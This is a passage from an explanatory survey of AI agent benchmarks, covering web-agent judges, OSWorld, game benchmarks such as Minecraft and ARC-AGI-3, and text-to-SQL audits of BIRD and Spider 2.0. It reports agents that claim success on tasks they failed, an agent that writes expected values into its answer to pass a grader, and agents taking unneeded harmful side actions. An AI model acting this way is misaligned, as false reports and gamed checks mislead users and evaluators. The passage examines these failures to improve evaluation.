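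Later models did not immediately score higher. In October 2025, Kapoor and Stroebl reported a best result of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold. They tested general models in two public scaffolds rather than finished products like Operator, so the lower score doesn't mean that agents had got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in the Browser Use scaffold, at a cost of $1,577, and 36.7% in SeeAct, at a cost of $246. The top five results were 3.3 points apart, less than one standard error of the difference. Scores had stagnated, but the benchmark was not saturated, because Operator had already scored higher.

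### How model judges go wrong

To find out why judges err, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks and had experts label each one. A second expert labelled some of the runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. The researchers then tested 12 model judges. For each judge, at most 70% of the runs it marked as successful were real successes.

The judges often accepted what the agent wrote about its own work. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A third agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote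 that the agent had bought it.

WebJudge avoids part of this problem by ignoring the agent's final answer, but an agent could then find the right page, misreport what is on it and still pass. When WebJudge used o4-mini to grade Lù and colleagues' runs, 82.0% of the runs it passed were real successes, slightly below the 83.8% for the benchmarks' official rules. But it was so strict that its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average, slightly more than the rules' 9.8.

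*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%, compared with 1% to 8% for the paper's own judge. That judge writes its criteria before it is given the run, so it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, because the one that matters can be missed when a judge gets every screenshot at once and may be left out when it gets only the last few.

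They also score how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page without a password gets full marks for its work but fails on the outcome. Most web benchmarks record only the outcome, so an agent's score can fall because a website now restricts automated visitors more tightly.

### The desktop counterpart

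*OSWorld* applies the WebArena approach to a whole computer. Its tasks include editing spreadsheets, slides and images on a Linux machine, and a script checks the final state of the files and programs. There are 369 tasks, or 361 without those that need Google Drive. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at launch completed 12.24%.

OSWorld is meant to test whether an agent can operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, but many of its tasks can be done partly or entirely without doing so. Epoch AI inspected every task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, where the user types commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short programs. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in a table with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python. An agent could therefore improve its score by getting better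 at programming without getting better at using a screen.

Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. One grader accepts any smaller zoom level when the user asks to "zoom out a little bit", so shrinking the page to an unreadable 10% passes. Another requires a car hire to begin and end at noon, although the instruction gives no time. Another problem is that about 10% of tasks depend on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use Chrome, lowering one agent's score on that group by 28 percentage points.

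Updates to OSWorld have repaired many of these faults but made scores harder to compare over time. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even though the agents are the same. An update in July 2025 changed most of the instructions and graders, and another 10% of the instructions had changed by the time of Epoch AI's review.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 2026, ranks an agent from Intelligence Indeed first, at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without writing code to carry out its actions. If every seriously faulty task rejected correct work, the highest possible score would be about 90%. Some of those tasks accept incorrect work instead, so the limit is probably a little higher, but the leader must be close to it.

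| Benchmark | Best score | Human score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 74.3% on 799 tasks | 78.2% | unclear, because systems use different corrections |
| Online-Mind2Web | 61.3% with human grading (April 2025) | not reported | not in 2025, and those scores are now old |
| OSWorld | 90.2% (August 2026) | 72.4% | nearly |

### What these benchmarks leave out

All of these benchmarks avoid parts of the web that cause people trouble. WebArena's software logs the agent in before the task begins. Xue and colleagues excluded sites that block bots, and Akkil and colleagues changed "book a hotel" to "find a hotel". These choices are reasonable, since a test shouldn't make hundreds of real reservations, but a high score on live sites is therefore little evidence that an agent can sign in, pay and receive a confirmation. WebArena does include purchases, but only in a shop that takes no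 real payments.

The tasks are also short. Students needed less than two minutes for a typical WebArena task, and the median OSWorld task takes six actions. Newer benchmarks have longer tasks. WebChoreArena adds 532 longer and more tedious chores on WebArena's sites (*ColorBrowserAgent*, 2026). *OSWorld2.0*, the successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Its graders check many separate points in each task (Epoch AI, *OSWorld 2.0*), so an agent can earn a partial score as well as a full pass.

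Copied websites are more reliable than real ones, which can load slowly, fail halfway through a form or show unexpected pop-ups, and some of which carry attacks. *WAREX* adds such faults to existing benchmarks, including WebArena and WebVoyager, and reports that success rates drop significantly. A score from a stable copy is therefore best read as what an agent can do when nothing goes wrong on the website's side.

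The risk that web benchmarks measure least is that an agent will take a harmful action it didn't need to take. An agent that buys the requested laptop and also an unwanted warranty has done harm, but a grader that looks only for the laptop will pass it. A pass rate also counts an agent that bought the wrong thing the same as one that bought nothing. Lù and colleagues asked their experts to mark runs with unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and their figures imply about 72 such runs out of 1,106, or 6.5%. When they had GPT-4o mini look for the same problem, only 6.5% to 7.2% of its warnings were right, which is hardly better than picking runs at random. Newer judges are probably better, and Rosset and colleagues' judge includes a separate search for side effects. On copied sites, a grader can check the stored records directly, as the script in the kettle example does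 when it confirms that every other order is unchanged.

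## What do open-world games test, and can they be saturated?

A game is easier to preserve than a website. Researchers can run their own copy, where an agent's mistakes harm nobody, start every agent from the same saved world, and read the result directly from the game's records.

Minecraft, where players dig, build and fight in a world made of blocks, has no set goal, unlike a task such as cancelling an order, which has one goal and takes a few steps. Most things worth doing in the game depend on a long chain of earlier steps. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, which requires a wooden one. Players see only what is around them, so they have to explore and remember where they have been. Early agents rarely finished ambitious tasks, so researchers usually score how far an agent got instead of recording a pass or a fail.

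### From tasks to milestones

*MineDojo* (2022) turned Minecraft into a suite of thousands of tasks described in ordinary language, about 100 times as many as earlier Minecraft benchmarks had. Some of MineDojo's tasks, such as "build an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool", are hard to grade automatically.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that ran on GPT-4, was evaluated with measures that are easier to check. It wrote short programs to control its character and saved the ones that worked in a skill library for reuse. One measure was how many distinct items it obtained, and another was how soon it reached milestones in the game's technology tree, from wooden tools to diamond ones. The item count ignores difficulty, since ten kinds of flower count as much as ten kinds of iron tool. Milestones reflect difficulty better, but they measure only progress along a fixed path through an open-ended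 game.

### Playing from the screen or through tools

Voyager received the state of the game as text instead of looking at the screen, and acted by calling ready-made functions. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such help matters. Its Minecraft benchmark has 70 player-made maps, a ten-hour run in which the agent starts with no items and tries to defeat the Ender Dragon, and eight survival stages that each start from a prepared world. The score on a stage is the percentage of its checkpoints that the agent reaches.

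Four systems played the stages through three interfaces. The "screen" interface provides screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse. "Basic tools" replace these with text reports and commands for actions such as mining a block. "Macro tools" add routines that find paths, collect materials in bulk and fight the dragon, and they reveal objects a player couldn't see. The game kept running while the models generated their responses.

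| System | Screen | Basic tools | Macro tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 12.8 | 35.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 | 28.6 | 80.6 |

The systems rank in the same order in every column, but the stages look very hard in the first and nearly solved in the last. The prewritten routines account for much of the score in the last column. Going from basic to macro tools added 48 points to Opus 5.5's score on the stages. The same change added 11 points on a set of 20 player-made maps with mazes, jumping courses and puzzles, which the routines don't cover.

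Xie and colleagues also separately varied the agent's observations and its controls, pausing the game while the model generated each response. Opus 5.5 scored 38.4 using screenshots and a keyboard and mouse. Replacing only the screenshots with text barely changed the score (38.6), and replacing only the keyboard and mouse with commands lowered it by about 6 points. Replacing both raised it to 81.0. Mining a block requires both locating it and steering accurately, so making only one of these easier helps little. A benchmark with a programming interface therefore mostly tests planning and knowledge of the game, while playing from the screen also tests perception, control and speed.

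*ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-6 Astra cleared the game's orc starting zone in 40 minutes without dying. The model read network messages from the server and files of quest data, neither of which an ordinary player has, and never saw a picture of the game.

### Two rankings from the same game

*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li et al., 2026) uses Minecraft to test navigation. Its 180 tasks take place in replicas of 30 real locations, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. The agent must visit between 2 and 12 named places in order, then declare that it has finished. It sees screenshots and a map, and can write scripts to control its movements. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%.

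Astra came first in Mine Odyssey but last in LiveCraft's main setting, where DeepSeek almost tied with Opus 5.5 on the survival stages. One reason is that Astra gives up early. Xie and colleagues found that it ended all 16 of its screen-controlled stage runs itself, with most of the time left. When it had basic tools and the game paused between its moves, it used all ten hours of the long run and scored 43.4, within the range of the other three systems. Giving up early is a weakness, but it is not the same as being unable to play. Another difference is that Mine Odyssey has no monsters, so an agent loses little by reacting slowly.

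Even within Mine Odyssey, the gap between the top two, Astra and Opus 5.5, depends on the measure. Cao and colleagues also weight each success by how direct the route was, which cuts Astra's lead from 11.7 points to 3.4. This suggests that Opus 5.5 took somewhat shorter routes when it succeeded. Both benchmarks measure something narrower than "skill at Minecraft".

### What other games isolate

NetHack is a dungeon game displayed in text characters. It generates new levels for each game and death is permanent, so it tests caution over thousands of moves. *BALROG* (2024) is a suite of six games for language models, of which NetHack is the hardest, and it scores progress as a percentage. GPT-4o had the best overall score at launch, with 32%, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. Adding images made the models play worse.

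The interface also affects scores in NetHack. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 made 1.78% progress when it chose single key presses and 4.64% when it could call ready-made skills. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra built its own scaffold and won the game on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns.

Crafter, another game in BALROG, is a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that scores achievements such as gathering materials and making tools. GPT-4o reached 33% in 2024. Players can earn their scores in very different ways. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a small network from scratch on Crafter's successor, Craftax, with no text or guides, until it earned 71% of the maximum score. The network needed 20 billion steps of practice, whereas a language model in BALROG starts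 with knowledge from its training data and gets at most a few thousand moves in a game.

Pokémon has a story to follow, so researchers can measure how long an agent takes to reach a given point. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the frames an agent takes to earn the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or roughly 11 minutes. Record-holders have practised the route many times, so this comparison is much harsher than one with an ordinary player. All three models earned the badge, so they would tie if the score recorded only that.

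In Factorio, players build automated factories. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tests models on 24 tasks with fixed resources and one open-ended task, to build the largest factory possible. Models worked out how to use electric drills but failed at complex products such as electronic circuits. These results date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

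### Games that nobody has played before

The ARC Prize Foundation built *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to test how well an agent learns an unfamiliar game. Its in-house studio made 135 small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, and 110 of them are private. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The game waits for each move, so speed of reaction doesn't matter. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs:

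level score = [min(1.15, human actions / agent actions)]²

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level earns 25% for that level, and one that uses ten times as many earns 1%. An agent that passed every level with five times the human number of actions would score only about 4%, so an agent can score low despite passing many levels. Later levels count for more, but even an agent that matched the human baseline on the first of five levels and then failed the rest would score about 7%. The best model's 0.50% in March 2026 was therefore very poor, even allowing for the strict scoring.

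The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on tests in which ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. An average person might still fail many of the games. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it, so that baseline is harder to beat than an average over everyone who tried.

### One model with two scaffolds

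If one agent finishes a Pokémon game with a scaffold that draws a map and keeps a list of goals, while another gets stuck with only screenshots, the difference could come from the model, the map, the goal list or luck. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same model with and without each aid.

ARC Prize made this kind of comparison on the 55 ARC-AGI-3 games it uses to test commercial models. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the adapter at maximum reasoning effort, and 38.6% and 98.4% at medium effort. The adapter also cut the cost of the medium-effort test from about $48,000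 to $19,000, because the model solved games in fewer moves.

The model and the games were the same, so the scaffold must explain nearly all of a gap this large. Astra could evidently work out the rules, but it lost track of them when it had to rely on its own notes. The comparison doesn't show how much another model would gain, and the gap varies a lot between models.

| Model | Best score listed by ARC Prize | Standard scaffold |
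|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The best scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard and the standard scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra leads in one column and Fable 5.2 in the other, so the top-ranked model depends on the scaffold.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context roughly tripled that. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard setup without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. That is a good reason to publish a standard score, but a setup that discards a model's reasoning after each move isn't neutral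 if some models depend on that reasoning more than others. The score with the adapter is more useful to someone choosing a product, because it is closer to how the product works.

The result also weakens an argument in the ARC-AGI-3 paper. The paper concluded that the format in which models received the games wasn't limiting their performance, because a hand-built scaffold had raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game using the same format. The same scaffold left it at 0.0% on another game. Success on one game doesn't rule out that the format lowered scores on others, and the later gains suggest that it lowered them a lot.

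### Knowing the guide and playing the game

Guides to popular games are almost certainly in language models' training data. MineDojo also collected YouTube videos, wiki pages and Reddit posts about Minecraft for agents to learn from. Providing such material for a software benchmark would be close to giving agents the answers. Human players read guides too, so in a game it is more like ordinary preparation, but a high score may then reflect recall as much as skill.

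Kenny's NetHack win is an open-book result, because Astra could consult even the game's source code. But Kenny points out that a model can explain a monster's powers and then fail to use that knowledge when it meets the monster. Epoch AI tested this with Earthborne Rangers, an open-world card game, by giving agents a guide with all the advice that an experienced player could think of. These agents achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives than agents that had played ten times and taken their own notes. The note-taking agents had learnt little, so the small gain suggests that applying good advice was harder than discovering it.

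When levels are randomly generated, as in NetHack, an agent can know the rules in advance but not where the stairs will be. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the suite's evaluators run each task 5 to 25 times with different random seeds. LiveCraft uses a fixed seed for each task, which makes runs easier to compare but would let a developer record where the diamonds are.

New games guard better against memorisation because no guides to them exist. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3's private games are therefore good evidence that leading models can work out unfamiliar rules. Developers could still have trained their models on thousands of invented games of the same type, which would make the format familiar even if each game was new. Models also don't necessarily memorise solutions to well-known games. Quesma (2026) tested for this in Baba Is You, a popular puzzle game, and found no sign that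 models knew the solutions.

Altering a game can reveal which part of it is hard. *DiG-bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of text-based games, includes a side experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, their logic kept as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official benchmark, cleared every level of all five. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the public games are easier than the private ones, the official score also penalises wasted moves, and some of the spatial puzzles were lost in the conversion to text. But the gap is so large that much of the original difficulty probably lay in seeing and tracking the grid, as it did in Minecraft.

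### Do open-ended scores escape saturation?

A progress score saturates when agents reach the end of its list of checkpoints. With macro tools, Opus 5.5 completed seven of LiveCraft's eight stages. In the ten-hour run with the game paused between its moves, it defeated the dragon and reached 73 of the 76 checkpoints. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.95% in less than six months. The five highest scores on its leaderboard are now within 2.6 points of each other and close to the maximum, which meets both of Akhtar and colleagues' conditions for saturation. The best score with the standard scaffold is 81.2%, so whether the games are saturated depends on the setup. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch a successor in early 2027.

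Harder settings can delay saturation. The card game Slay the Spire has several difficulty levels. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models, which could barely win months earlier, now win more than 90% of games at the easiest level and up to 20% at the hardest. Measuring speed also helps, as the Pokémon results show. Factorio's open-ended task has no natural maximum, since a factory can always grow.

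Even a score with no ceiling can fail to separate agents if luck affects it too much. One early death or lucky find can change hours of play, and long games are expensive to repeat. GPT-5's single-key NetHack games cost about $50 each, so it played 32 instead of the usual 64. LiveCraft's results come from one run per task, so the 2.6-point gap between Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek on the survival stages is too small to interpret. Astra won NetHack once in three attempts, which shows that it can win but is compatible with a win rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

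There is also little evidence that skill at games predicts skill at anything else. Xie and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5.5 completes 64.8% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, yet it fully completed none of LiveCraft's 29 default tasks from the screen. GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten Pokémon FireRed when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's rank differs so much between two Minecraft benchmarks that a game score may not reliably predict performance even on other tasks in the same game.

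## Do database benchmarks measure the ability to answer questions from data?

Database benchmarks rely on a reference query that a person wrote for each question, because no software records the right answer the way a game records whether an agent has found a diamond. Audits have found faults in more than half of the examples in two leading benchmarks, and according to one audit, these faults change which agent ranks first.

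Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question into a query in SQL, the language most databases use. The grader runs the agent's query and the reference query on the same test database and passes the agent if the results match. Execution accuracy is the pass rate under this rule.

### Two wrong verdicts from one small table

Suppose a shop's database has this table of orders:

| Order | Customer | Month |
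|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okafor | May |
| 2 | Lindqvist | May |
| 3 | Haddad | May |
| 4 | Okafor | June |

The question is "How many customers ordered in May?" The right query counts each customer once:

SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE month = 'May'

An agent that leaves out DISTINCT counts orders instead of customers. Nobody ordered twice in May, so the wrong query returns 3, the same as the correct query, and passes. If Haddad had placed a second order that month, the wrong query would return 4 and fail.

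Now suppose Haddad's second order is in the table, but the person who wrote the reference query forgot DISTINCT. The reference result is then 4, so an agent that correctly counts 3 customers fails and one that also forgets DISTINCT passes.

Sparse test data makes false passes more likely. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many wrong queries can return an empty result and so match a reference result that is also empty.

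### From Spider to Spider 2.0

Spider, which began at Yale in 2018, used databases with fairly simple structures. Its successor, BIRD, has 12,751 questions on 95 databases, according to the project's site, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The data comes from real sources and is often messy. Many questions come with a note that explains a term or gives a formula. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 39.3% with these notes and 26.8% without them. The test set is private, so researchers do most of their analysis on the 1,534 public development questions or on Mini-Dev, a subset of about 500.

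XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* has 632 tasks based on how companies use data. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a solution can need over 100 lines of SQL. The most popular version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 tasks on the cloud service Snowflake.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | not listed | 91.2% (2024) |
| BIRD | 39.3% (March 2023) | 80.0% (June 2026) |
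| Spider 2.0-Snow | 23.6% (o1-preview) | 90.3% (May 2026) |

The Spider figure comes from *Spider 2.0*, which used it to argue that the old benchmark had become too easy. On BIRD, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports 80.04% for Google's system, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's earlier single-model record was 76.13%, according to Google Cloud.

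The best score is now higher on Spider 2.0-Snow than on BIRD, although Spider 2.0-Snow has harder tasks. One possible reason is that XLANG Lab published the reference answers to all its tasks in December 2024, so developers can check their agents' work against them.

### How many passes are wrong?

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) tests BIRD for false passes. Its program translates the agent's query and the reference query into logical constraints, then searches for a small database on which the two give different results. If one query selects rows with an id above 1 and the other selects rows with an id above 2, a single row with id 2 is enough to show the difference. The program then runs both queries on the new database to confirm that their results differ.

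They tested ten systems this way, and every score fell by 10 to 14 points. A version of CSC-SQL dropped from 71.3% to 57.8%, and from first place to fourth. But when the researchers checked 50 mismatches between CSC-SQL's queries and the reference queries by hand, they found that the reference was wrong in most cases. The agent's query was at fault in only 26%, and the question was ambiguous in another 10%.

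One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query is meant to exclude two normal values, but its condition excludes only one. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this reference. On the official test data, a correct query happens to return the same date of birth as the faulty reference, so it passes.

CSC-SQL had 207 passes that the stricter check rejected. If the agent was wrong in 26% of them, about 54 were false passes, which inflated its score by 3.5 points. Counting all 207 as false would put the inflation at 13.5 points. The small sample makes this estimate uncertain, but the upper end of the 95% interval is only about 5 points.

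Wrong references also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. At least nine of the ten systems failed each of 294 questions, out of 1,533. If wrong references caused all of these failures, the noise ceiling is about 81%. Some of the 294 questions are presumably hard, so the true ceiling may be higher.

### What the experts found

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the questions, notes and reference queries in BIRD Mini-Dev. An AI reviewer first examined each example, running up to 30 steps of checks on the database before writing a report. It flagged 274 of the 498 distinct examples. Two of the four researchers independently checked every flagged example, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed errors in 228. They then added errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise and looked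 for similar mistakes in the same databases, which brought the number of examples with errors to 263, or 52.8%.

A check of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks with public reference queries found errors in 76, or 62.8%. These tasks aren't a random sample, so the rate may differ in the rest of the benchmark.

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | it includes the end points of a range that the question excludes | 77 | 37 |
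| The query misreads the data | it credits a post to people who edited it | 152 | 44 |
| The subject knowledge is wrong | it treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either of two columns | 78 | 18 |

Some examples have more than one kind of error. In Spider 2.0-Snow, one reference query swaps latitude and longitude, so it looks up weather data for the wrong location.

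An error in an example doesn't always lead to a wrong grade. Some BIRD notes define a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth. This can be wrong by a year, but an agent that follows the note will match the reference answer. Other teams have found fewer errors. Arcwise reported errors in 161 Mini-Dev questions (32.3%), and *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the development questions (about 27%).

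The audit may also have missed errors, because the researchers did not examine every unflagged example in full. Zhu and Choi (2026) later used the same kind of AI reviewer on BIRD's training questions in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*. It caught only 24.5% of the errors that human experts found.

### Do the errors change the ranking?

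To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 development questions at random and corrected 48 of them. They rewrote questions, notes and reference queries, and added rows to some databases so that wrong queries would no longer pass by luck. They then tested agents on both the original and corrected versions, using all 16 open-source agents from BIRD's leaderboard that they could reproduce.

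Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first with GenaSQL. MAC-SQL rose nine places, while GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine. Contextual-SQL, the original leader, fell to seventh.

A sample of 100 questions is too small to support most of these individual moves. The standard error of a 62% score is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or 4.9 points. MAC-SQL's reported gain of 29.3% implies that its score rose from 58% to 75%, so only four points, less than one standard error, separated seventh place from fourteenth on the original questions.

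An agent changes rank only if its score changes by more or less than the others' scores. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 fails into passes and 8.0 passes into fails, a net gain of 8.4 points. With about 24 changed verdicts per agent, the standard error of one agent's gain is roughly √24, or 4.9 points. An agent would therefore need a change below about −1 point or above about +18 to differ clearly from the average:

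| Agent | Change in score | Change in rank | Clearly different from the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | +19 | up 6 | barely |
| GenaSQL | +17 | up 5 | no |
| MAC-SQL | +17 | up 9 | no |
| GSR | about +2 | down 9 | no |
| SFT CodeS-15B | −4 | down 1 | yes |

The other three agents whose scores fell, including OpenSearch-SQL and Contextual-SQL, are close to the lower limit. By this rough test, between two and five of the 16 agents changed by clearly more or less than average. The test is somewhat strict, because one corrected reference can change the results of several agents at once, and such shared changes don't affect the ranking.

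The evidence that the ranking as a whole changed is stronger. Jin and colleagues compared rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. Before any corrections, the ranking on the 100 sampled questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the small sample had largely preserved the order. After the corrections, the ranking on those 100 questions correlated at only 0.32 with the ranking before them. With 16 agents, the 95% interval for the 0.32 figure runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, still below 0.85, so chance in choosing the questions is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

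However, the new order depends on what the experts chose to correct. When they fixed only the reference queries, but not the faulty questions and notes, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. The corrected subset is good evidence that BIRD's original order is unreliable, but it doesn't establish which agent is best.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, stricter tests lowered scores without clearly changing the ranking of agents. One likely reason for the difference is that some database agents learn from BIRD's training questions, which contain the same kinds of mistakes. Contextual-SQL uses a model trained on those questions to choose its final answer, and OpenSearch-SQL looks up similar ones as it works. Both agents lost points when the reference answers were improved.

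Zhu and Choi's training experiments support this explanation. Experts found errors in 61% of the training examples they checked. Training Kimi-K2.6 on the original data lowered its score on a corrected version of Mini-Dev by 7.0 points, while training it on a smaller, corrected set raised the score by 7.2. In another test, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

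### Corrected versions

The BIRD team corrected the development set in September 2023, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%. The later audits show that many errors remained. XLANG Lab updated Spider 2.0's reference queries in October 2025, two months after the version that Jin and colleagues checked, so the 62.8% error rate may no longer apply.

Jin and colleagues also released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. One fixes every error they found, and the other fixes only the reference queries. In the second version, they and Arcwise changed 80 of the 498 queries (16.1%), which is another sign that the share of wrong grades is well below 52.8%.

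Zhu and Choi tested five older systems on the fully corrected version. OpenSearch-SQL came first with 88.2%, followed by GenaSQL with 84.9% and Contextual-SQL with 79.1%. In the 100-question test, OpenSearch-SQL had come eleventh. The new order may reflect the models as much as the scaffolds, because Zhu and Choi had replaced the older models inside OpenSearch-SQL and GenaSQL with GPT-5.2.

Their own system scored 94.2%, which they describe as human-level because data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on BIRD. That comparison is weak, since the human participants answered questions from the private test set and were graded against its original references. Their high score is also surprising, because careful people should have failed more often if the test set had as many wrong references as the development set seems to have. Either the test set is cleaner, or the participants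 shared some of the benchmark authors' assumptions.

The corrected version already leaves little room for improvement. Zhu and Choi found that 69% of their system's remaining failures on the two corrected sets came from reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. A higher score would mostly show that an agent was better at guessing which reading the question writer intended.

### When the data changes

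A correct reference answer can also become outdated. Some of Spider 2.0-Snow's databases contain data that their owners keep updating, while the stored answers stay the same, a problem called data drift. In one task, the stored answer for a change in house prices is 6.55, but the current data gives 6.8, so an agent that queries the current data correctly will fail.

Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examined 32 tasks on which the company's system did not match the stored answer. It attributed 20 to data drift, five to differences between Snowflake and BigQuery (where many of the queries were first written), three to databases no longer available, and only four to mistakes by the system.

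A company has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its system's failures, and some of these classifications are doubtful. One case listed as drift has the same rows in a different order, and another involves data that was never available on Snowflake. Without the old data, it can be hard to tell an outdated answer from a faulty query. A better test would be to rerun any public reference queries and check whether they still produce the stored answers.

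In its notes, XLANG Lab gives a different reason for changes in scores. It says the questions stay fixed, but scores may shift slightly as the team checks its grading. The lab also logs changes to the examples and updates the leaderboard accordingly. Neither practice would prevent answers from becoming outdated between updates.

Even if Emergence AI is right about all 20 cases, drift affects only 3.7% of the benchmark's tasks. That is far below the error rate Jin and colleagues found, but almost as large as the 4-point gap between the top two systems. A gap that small may therefore not be enough to rank agents tested months apart. The company has released a revised version, Spider2-E, which removes 23 unstable or unavailable tasks.

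The original grader checks only the final results, so an agent can pass by writing the expected values into its answer without getting them from the database. Emergence AI found one such case and added a check for it to the revision.

### Beyond one question and one query

In BIRD, the agent gets a single question about data that doesn't change, often with a note explaining the difficult terms. Success on BIRD carries over poorly to larger databases. CHESS tied for first on the corrected BIRD questions, but on Spider 2.0-Snow it scored only 1.28% with GPT-4o, while a simpler scaffold that let the same model explore the database scored 12.98%. The design of CHESS therefore seems to suit BIRD much better than company-sized databases.

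Spider 2.0 is closer to office work but still easier in some ways. Many of its databases contain public material, such as patents and cryptocurrency transactions, and XLANG Lab supplies well-prepared documentation. A company's private database may have undocumented columns and terms that only its employees understand, so the 90.3% score is weak evidence of how well an agent would do there.

Neither benchmark's standard format lets the agent ask what a question means, as a human analyst could, so the agent has to guess when something is unclear. Emergence AI found an average of 10 to 12 unclear points per question in Spider 2.0. In one task, for example, the agent must work out how many days passed between each visitor's first visit and first purchase. The answer can depend on the time zone and on what counts as a visit.

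*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) adds this missing conversation. Its full set has 600 tasks, each with an ambiguous request and a follow-up. A simulated user answers the agent's questions. In one setting, the conversation follows a fixed pattern, while in the other the agent decides when to ask the user and when to explore the database. Tasks can also require adding, changing or deleting data. The simulated user could also introduce errors by revealing too much or giving a misleading answer, so *BIRD-INTERACT* tests it separately.

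LiveSQLBench also includes tasks that change a database, and lets readers compare models on tasks from particular months. It grades ordinary questions by comparing results with a reference, and changes to the data by running test cases. Like the graders of software and web tasks, these test cases can miss harmful side effects, such as deleting another customer's record.

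## How much of a high score comes from having seen the answers?

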